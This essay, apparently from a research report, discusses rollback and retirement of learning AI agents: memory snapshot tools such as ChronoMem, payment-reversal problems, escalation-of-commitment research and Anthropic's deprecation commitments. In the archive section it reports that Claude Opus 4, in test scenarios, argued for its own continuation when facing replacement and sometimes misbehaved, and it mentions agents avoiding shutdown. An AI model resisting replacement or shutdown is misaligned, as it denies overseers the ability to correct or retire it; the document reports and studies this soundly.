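Developers sometimes revert a model already in use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. But no known public record shows how often developers revert Composer or similar systems, or the recommendation systems that video and shopping sites retrain on their users' latest behaviour. The available cases show that continual learning can work alongside frequent rollback, at least when one team controls a shared model, saves its state regularly and measures its performance constantly. These cases don't show how people behave when each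 agent has its own history with one operator.

### Rollback in agents with memory

Few studies of agents with text memory address rollback. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that 269 deal with retrieving stored material, 200 with writing it, 66 with deleting it, and 27, or about 6 percent, with any form of rollback. None of the works published before 2025 offered rollback, compared with 9.5 percent of those from 2026.

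Those 27 works cover three quite different tasks:

| What someone wants to undo | How they might do it |
|---|---|
| Internal state, such as a false note | Restore an earlier copy of the memory |
| A workflow, such as a half-finished travel booking | Reverse the completed steps, for example by cancelling the hotel when the flight is unavailable |
| An outside effect, such as a payment or an email | Ask for a refund or send a correction, which may not work |

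Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high for outside effects, the hardest kind to reverse. They also found no work that reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. Training engineers can see the effect of a rollback in the loss within minutes, but an operator who restores an agent's memory has no published success rate to rely on.

The survey covers research but not products, so it may understate what operators can do. A company whose agent keeps its notes in ordinary files can copy the folder every night with standard backup software, which would not merit a research paper. The copies would also take up little storage. If an agent changed its memory ten times a day and each complete copy took up one megabyte, a year of copies would fill less than four gigabytes. A single checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model is almost 200 times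 as large as that year of copies.

Commercial tools have also begun to offer partial rollback. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes Vertex AI Memory Bank, a Google service that can return an individual memory to an earlier version. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, can rewind a single session, but this does not restore information shared across sessions or anything in outside systems.

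Restoring entries one by one is difficult when notes depend on one another. If an agent has used a false note to write ten others, an operator has to find and correct all of them. Ding and colleagues examined the controls in several widely used assistants and found that people can usually view, edit or delete memories but can rarely see which ones the assistant derived from others. People also may not know what the memory contains. In one audit that the survey describes, ChatGPT had created 96 percent of 2,050 stored memories without being asked.

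### How ChronoMem restores a memory

ChronoMem, the system that Su and colleagues built, avoids searching for dependent notes by restoring the entire memory at once. Whenever the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem does four things:

1. It adds the change to an event log, a list of every change in order.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory as a new version.
3. It writes a short description of what changed.
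4. It marks the new version as the current one.

ChronoMem completes these steps together or not at all, so a crash can't leave the memory half updated. The agent can then read only the version marked as current. Snapshots make restoration fast because ChronoMem doesn't have to replay the log from the beginning.

An operator can restore a version by its number or by describing it in ordinary language, for example by asking to return to the time before a planned trip to Paris. For a request in words, ChronoMem searches the version descriptions once by matching words and once by matching meaning. It gives each version a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each search and adds the two scores. A version that comes second in both searches gets 2/62, or 0.0323, and ranks just above one that comes first and fourth, which gets 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320. Another model can then re-examine the leading candidates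 before ChronoMem chooses one. ChronoMem loads the chosen snapshot, marks it as current and removes all later versions.

To test the system, Su and colleagues first let an agent take in a complete series of conversations. They then asked it to return to an earlier point and answer questions as though nothing had happened since. They compared ChronoMem with simpler methods on two sets of conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were as follows:

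| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to ignore later information | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Give it the full history with the same instruction | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Search for relevant memories | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 53.8% |

Two other small models showed the same pattern. Telling an agent to disregard a bad memory was therefore a poor substitute for removing it. Larger models might follow the instruction better, but an operator would have to test this before relying on it.

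ChronoMem was much less reliable at choosing which version to restore. On LoCoMo, it picked the right version for 20.5 percent of requests, and the right version was among its top five candidates for 38.9 percent. It did better on MemoryAgentBench, though Su and colleagues give its accuracy as 33.4 percent in one place and 39.4 percent in another. The test was harder than many real cases because the requests could not include dates or version numbers, whereas an operator often knows roughly when a problem began.

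Restoring a version in ChronoMem removes all later ones, so mistakenly choosing March instead of June would also discard three months of good memories. At best, someone could reconstruct them from the event log. Su and colleagues acknowledge that ChronoMem does not yet support parallel histories, which would let an operator try an old version while keeping the current one. An operator who hesitates to request a rollback in ordinary language may simply understand this risk.

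### Why restoring memory doesn't undo a payment

Restoring a snapshot, even perfectly, changes only the agent's memory. Suppose a builder's merchant uses an agent to pay its suppliers and saves a snapshot of the agent's memory on Monday evening. On Tuesday the agent correctly pays an $8,000 invoice from a timber supplier and records the payment. A fraudulent email also leads it to store a false bank account number for a steel supplier that day. On Wednesday it includes the false number in a weekly summary, which it saves in the finance team's shared folder.

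Suppose staff discover a fraud on Thursday and restore an agent's memory from Monday's snapshot. This removes a false account number from the agent's memory, but a summary in a shared folder still contains it. If the agent reads the summary on Friday, it may learn the number again.

The timber payment creates a different problem. The money has left the bank, but the agent no longer remembers sending it, so it may treat the invoice as unpaid and pay another $8,000. Payment services can often recognise a repeated request by its reference number. But Ding and colleagues explain that an agent restarted from a snapshot may phrase its requests slightly differently, and an outside service may treat them as new.

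To roll back safely, the merchant needs a record of payments that the rollback doesn't erase, and a way to find every document that contains the false number. ChronoMem provides neither, because Su and colleagues designed it to restore only the agent's memory. Without these, staff would have to compare three days of the agent's actions with bank statements and shared files. Checking three months of actions could take weeks.

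### Missing tools or attachment

Poor tools can make an operator reluctant to roll back an agent even if the operator feels no attachment to it. They raise the cost of the operation, and they make it less likely that the rollback will remove the fault. Suppose a fault would cause $20,000 of harm and the learned state has a replacement cost of $6,000:

| | Good tools | Poor tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rollback removes the fault | 95% | 60% |
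| Expected harm averted | $19,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of the operation | $500 | $12,000 |
| Total cost, including lost learning | $6,500 | $18,000 |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No |

In this example, the operator with poor tools adds nothing for attachment, but an outsider who knew only the harm and the replacement cost would conclude that the operator was adding at least $14,000 for it.

No known study has measured how much of operators' reluctance to roll back an agent comes from attachment and how much from missing tools. The split probably depends on what the operator would have to undo. If the agent's notes are plain files that are copied every night, restoring them is easy, so missing tools are a weak excuse for delay. If the agent has also sent payments, signed contracts or supplied information to other agents, the lack of tools to undo those actions could explain most or all of the operator's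 hesitation.

Engineers often roll back models during training, where they have excellent tools for it, which is consistent with the idea that better tools make rollback more likely. But these engineers also have clear measurements of failure and little personal history with the model, so comparing model training with agent memory can't isolate the effect of the tools.

Attachment could also be one reason that teams lack rollback tools. A team too attached to its agent to consider resetting it has little reason to pay for snapshots or practise restoring them. The team could later say truthfully that a rollback would be too difficult, even though its own attachment had helped make it so. To separate the effects of attachment from those of poor tools, researchers could study companies before and after they introduce a reliable way to restore their agents. If the delay between finding a serious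 fault and correcting it shrank sharply, poor tools had probably caused much of it. If staff trusted the new tools and still waited just as long, attachment would become a more likely explanation.

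## Measures that could keep correction and retirement easy

An operator may put off a rollback because it is difficult, because they overestimate what it would destroy, or because they are attached to the agent. Most measures address only one of these causes. No known study has tested these measures on people who run learning agents, so the best evidence comes from experiments on failing business projects.

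### Scheduled snapshots and practised rollbacks

Regularly saving a copy of an agent's learned state limits how much learning a later rollback can destroy. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent, which improves steadily for 60 days, develops a fault on day 20 that staff discover on day 30. If they save a copy every night, they can return to day 19 and lose about $2,600 of learning. If they save one only at the end of each month, they must start again from a blank agent and lose $9,000. If the expected harm from the fault is $4,000 and the rollback operation costs $500, rolling back is worthwhile only with nightly copies.

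Because some faults go unnoticed for months, the company also needs older copies. It could keep daily copies for two weeks, weekly ones for three months and monthly ones for a year, about 39 in all. The copies may contain customer data that the company has since deleted from the live agent, and restoring one would bring that data back.

Staff could also practise rollbacks every few months by restoring a copy in a test environment. They would learn how long a rollback takes and whether the copies work. Tools such as ChronoMem can restore the agent's memory, so the practice should focus on what they don't reverse, such as payments already sent. Practice would make rollbacks easier and more predictable, but an attached operator might still avoid them.

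### Readable notes and a wiped copy

Legible notes keep the replacement cost R low because an operator can edit them or pass them to a successor, but they can't capture every skill and they need upkeep. If each note records the conversation or document it came from, staff can more easily find everything that depends on a false one.

Regularly comparing the experienced agent with a wiped copy corrects mistaken estimates of R. Suppose the experienced agent completes 95 percent of its tasks and the wiped copy completes 90 percent. If they work on separate tasks, the company needs about 430 tasks from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the company gave the copy ten tasks a day, the comparison would take about six weeks. During that time, the copy's work would be slightly worse than the experienced agent's.

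But better information may not change the decision. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. They were strongly biased toward continuing, and improving their information did little to reduce the bias. Measuring R may therefore help most when the company has decided in advance what to do at each value.

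### Stop criteria fixed in advance

*Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to stop people from putting more money into a losing project. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them. Making failure less threatening also worked well, as did judging people on how they made decisions instead of on the results. *The psychology of project termination* (Meyer, 2013) reports that minimum targets reduced this spending the most.

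FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate these results. That attempt tested only the effect of how people are judged and found none in two experiments, even though the second used a stronger version of the treatment and more participants. The finding on minimum targets has not been replicated, but this work does not contradict it.

*Pulling the Plug* casts some doubt on stopping rules that people write for themselves. Executives who committed at launch to their own rules were not much readier to stop, whereas a predetermined rule was among the most effective measures. People may find it easier to reinterpret a rule they wrote. A company could therefore have its risk department write the criteria for an agent. The criteria might require staff to pause the agent on the day it promises a third refund that the company doesn't owe, and to restore a clean snapshot if they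 can't find the cause within three days.

Criteria are probably most useful when the evidence is unclear. In one laboratory experiment, people whose early results were ambiguous increased their spending on marketing a failing software product, while people with clear results did not. Having a standard to judge the results by reduced this increase. Many faults in learning agents are ambiguous at first, appearing as an occasional odd reply that could be chance.

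A badly written criterion can count sunk costs. Meyer described a troubled project to 482 people, most of whom had experience with projects. It was expected to cost $25 million and earn a 30 percent return, which implies a benefit of $32.5 million, but its forecast cost had risen to $33.5 million. Sixty-four percent chose to continue it. Meyer attributes their choice to optimism because the project would lose money overall, but that calculation includes money already spent.

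A rule to retire an agent once its total cost exceeds its total benefit would wrongly include sunk costs. The rule should count only future harm and future costs. In one version of a hypothetical case, a company had already spent $20 million on a project. Finishing it would cost another $13.5 million and mean giving up $10 million in salvage, for a benefit of $32.5 million. That is a return of 38 percent, so continuing looks sensible. In another version, the company had spent only $5 million and the return on finishing was about 5 percent, so it could probably have used the money better elsewhere.

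Meyer also describes a proposal by Barry Staw and Jerry Ross to estimate, before a project begins, what it would cost to stop it. An agent's operator could estimate the cost of retirement after three, six and twelve months, and update the figures at each review. If the estimate rises quickly, the operator could save more of the agent's knowledge outside the agent before a fault makes the decision about retirement urgent.

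Staw and Ross also suggest protecting managers from losing their jobs over a failed project, while perhaps barring them from larger ones for a time. This addresses self-justification, because people have less need to defend a decision when their jobs don't depend on it. The evidence is weak, though. In a test in a working organisation, reducing the risk of failure did not reduce escalation. Letting people decide in private may not help either. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2022) found that people were as likely to escalate in private as in public, possibly because they had already absorbed how others would judge them.

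### A decision-maker who did not build the agent

*Pulling the Plug* found that bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better than a rule set in advance. None of the five measures it tested removed the bias completely.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* gives a clearer picture of how newcomers differ. In its repetition of Staw's experiment, 400 people divided $20 million between two divisions of a company. On average, they gave the following amounts to the division that had received money earlier:

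| Earlier results | They had chosen it themselves | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

Newcomers gave the failing division $1.42 million less than the people who had chosen it did, and the successful one $2.47 million less. Personal responsibility seems to have strengthened people's commitment whether or not the division was failing. A newcomer might therefore retire a faulty agent sooner, but also discard a good one too readily.

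Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, tested this with a real task in which students tried to circle a target share of the "a"s in a passage. Those who failed then planned how to divide two more minutes between the old goal and a new one. Some had set the goal themselves, some had received it from the experimenters, and some took it over from another person who had failed.

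| Source of the goal | Time given to the old goal | Willingness to continue, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Set it themselves | 71% | 85 out of 100 |
| Received it from the experimenters | 60% | 76 out of 100 |
| Took it over from someone else | 51% | 66 out of 100 |

In each experiment, only the groups in the first and last rows differed significantly from each other. The difference in the second experiment remained after Lee and colleagues accounted for how responsible people felt, which suggests that choosing a goal can keep people committed to it even without a need to justify themselves. But continuing wasn't clearly a mistake, because progress toward the old goal carried over. The newcomers' answers in the first experiment were also clustered around an even split, so they may have been indifferent rather than wiser.

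Studies of banks provide evidence from real decisions. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior executives left, banks set aside more for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans, but write-offs didn't predict departures. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* examines Indian banks whose chief executives left on reaching retirement age, so poor loans could not have caused their departure. Their successors also set aside more for future losses and reduced lending.

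Attachment is only one explanation for this pattern. A new chief executive can blame early losses on their predecessor, which gives them a selfish reason to report those losses quickly. A manager who takes over an AI agent may have the same incentive. This incentive could still be useful if the agent's builder has been hiding a fault, but a new manager who exaggerates the fault would waste useful things the agent has learned.

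Replacing the person may also achieve little if the replacement identifies with the builder. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) asked students to take over after another person's poor decision. Students who first imagined that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into the failing division than those told to be objective (Cohen's *d* = 0.58). A similar test about a badly performing employee found an effect of about the same size (*d* = 0.59). Economics students who had just written about working with others also invested more than those who had written about working alone (*d* = 0.96). The three experiments had only 55, 54 and 33 participants, so the true effects could be much smaller.

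Someone's opinion of the agent may matter more than whether they built it. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who had no responsibility for a decision but already favoured it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. By that finding, a manager who has praised an agent for months would be no better placed than its builder to decide on a rollback. The evidence that handing over the decision helps is also unsettled. FORRT lists a 2022 replication on changing who is responsible as mixed, and the replication's first experiment found no evidence of stability over time.

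A company could ask someone from another team to decide whether to retrain or retire the agent, using facts from its builder, including the latest comparison with a wiped copy. That person would need time to learn what the agent does, and might still underestimate knowledge that nobody has written down. An independent programmer has no other team to ask, and may have to rely on a fixed rule.

### Planned end dates and notice periods

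If an operator sets an end date when an agent starts work, staff must justify keeping the agent rather than retiring it. They also know from the beginning that the arrangement is temporary and can store useful lessons elsewhere as they go. However, a fixed end date may mean retiring a good agent. A review date avoids this, but only helps if the company examines the agent before renewing it. No known experiment has tested end dates for AI agents.

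Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each active model a date before which the company does not expect to retire it. The date for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, seven weeks after its date had passed. These dates help customers plan, but put no pressure on Anthropic to retire a model.

Notice periods give customers time to move. The dates Anthropic lists imply the following:

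| Announcement | Models | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Claude 1 and Claude Instant | 63 |
| January 2025 | Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | 181 |
| June 2025 | Opus 3 | 189 |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 3.5 | 76 |
| October 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 114 |
| December 2025 to November 2026 | Seven later models | 60 to 62 |

Anthropic now promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. An older version of its *Model Deprecations* page set the minimum at six months. Shorter notice lets the company retire models faster but gives customers less time to test a successor, so it may increase what they lose in the switch.

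Advance notice mainly reduces the practical part of the loss. It might also soften attachment by giving people time to prepare, but it gives them time to organise a protest too. Posts under #keep4o peaked around the retirement that OpenAI had announced, not around the earlier removal of the model without warning. Notice is also unsuitable for urgent faults. If a faulty agent causes $500 of harm a day, waiting 60 days costs $30,000, so an operator should be able to pause it at once.

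### Anthropic's archive of retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences about future models, but the company does not promise to act on those preferences.

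Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study old models. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it none.

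Anthropic hopes that changing how it trains and retires models will make them less likely to resist retirement. Neither its commitments nor its later update on Opus 3 reports a test of whether knowing about the archive changes a model's behaviour. In theory, it may not, because the agents that Soares and colleagues describe avoid shutdown to keep pursuing a goal, which a model can't do while its weights are only stored on a disk. An archive would reassure a model only if it cared about being preserved or expected to run again.

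The interviews are also weak evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a model's answers can depend on the context and on its trust in the company. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more help for attached users. Anthropic responded with an interview protocol and a support page.

Archiving a model costs little and makes its retirement less final for people. Keeping it available to the public costs much more. Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* questions this, arguing that a model someone runs once a month would need negligible computing power unless it was hard to set up.

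Anthropic's promise doesn't cover what a customer's agent has learned. An operator can archive the agent's notes, but requests to the underlying model fail once Anthropic retires it, so the operator could then revive the agent only on a different model. Someone who agrees to switch an agent off because "we can always bring it back" may therefore be relying on a model that Anthropic will retire within months.

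### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full new process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, which Anthropic published that February, the company kept the model available to all paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter after the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Opus 3 was to write weekly essays for at least three months, which staff would review but not edit.

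Anthropic calls Opus 3 "beloved by many users", including people inside the company. This case is closer to operator attachment than OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o, because some of the affection came from within the organisation that decided whether to keep the model running. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes Opus 3 as a special case. If attachment can keep a formally retired model running, it could also keep a faulty one running.

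But Anthropic had other reasons to make an exception for Opus 3, which it considers particularly interesting to study and says was its most aligned model at release. If the model has no serious fault, keeping it running may do little harm, and the decision could be sensible even without attachment. Its 189 days of notice are not a sign of favour, because Claude 2 had received almost as many.

Anthropic's later retirements suggest that it has not made the exception a general practice. By early December 2026 it had retired seven more models, and it planned to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Its deprecation page mentions no continued access to any of them, though Anthropic writes there that it hopes to make past models available again at some point. The archive may have made these retirements easier, but the record can't show whether it did, because Anthropic was already retiring models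 before it made the promise. The record is stronger evidence that affection influenced how Anthropic retired one model than that it stopped the company from retiring models in general.

Interviews and newsletters could also strengthen attachment by making a model seem more like an individual, which is close to what Bengio and Elmoznino warn against. A plain archive carries less of this risk. An operator could keep an agent's files, record why it was retired, and require it to pass the same tests as a new agent before anyone restores it.

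### Endings designed for users

No major companion service had a deliberately designed ending when Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote their study of chatbot losses in 2026. Users met sudden silence, unexplained changes or a standard company announcement. The researchers drew up four principles for doing better and illustrated them with prototypes:

- Make the ending clear. One prototype is a companion in the form of a cloud, with a limited life that users know about from the start.
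- Help people return to their own lives and goals instead of dwelling on the loss.
- Mark role-play as fiction, so that it serves as practice and not as a substitute for intimacy.
- Leave users with social skills that they can use with other people.

The principles draw partly on a theory of grief in which people recover by moving back and forth between facing a loss and attending to the rest of life. The researchers present the prototypes as illustrations to start discussion, not as proven treatments. In the Reddit posts they studied, people who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. Those people may have been readier to leave, so letting users choose when to end the relationship might not help everyone.

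A workplace could clearly mark the end of an agent's use. The team that worked with the agent could choose which of its lessons to keep, check that the successor has them, and set the hour at which the old agent stops. This control might reduce resistance with few drawbacks, provided that the team decides only how the agent retires, not whether it does.

### What the law requires

Legal duties could counter attachment by taking some of the choice away from the operator. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes such duties for high-risk systems, which include certain AI used in hiring or credit decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar means. It also addresses over-reliance on a system's output. Under Article 26, an organisation must suspend its use of a system if it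 has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

The Act also requires developers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into a system's learning after release. Changes that a developer planned and had assessed in advance don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

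A US law passed in December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application each time. The plan resembles a stop criterion written before anyone is attached to the result, but it governs the manufacturer's planned changes and wouldn't by itself make a hospital give up a device it likes.

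Rules written for fixed products may miss much of what an agent learns. Wilf-Townsend points out that parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models based on the computing power used to train them. That measure becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use. Regulators might respond by inspecting individual copies of a model, monitoring them continuously, or restricting how developers let them change. Continuous monitoring could reveal a fault that an attached operator would rather ignore, but it would also expose the private work the agent learned from.
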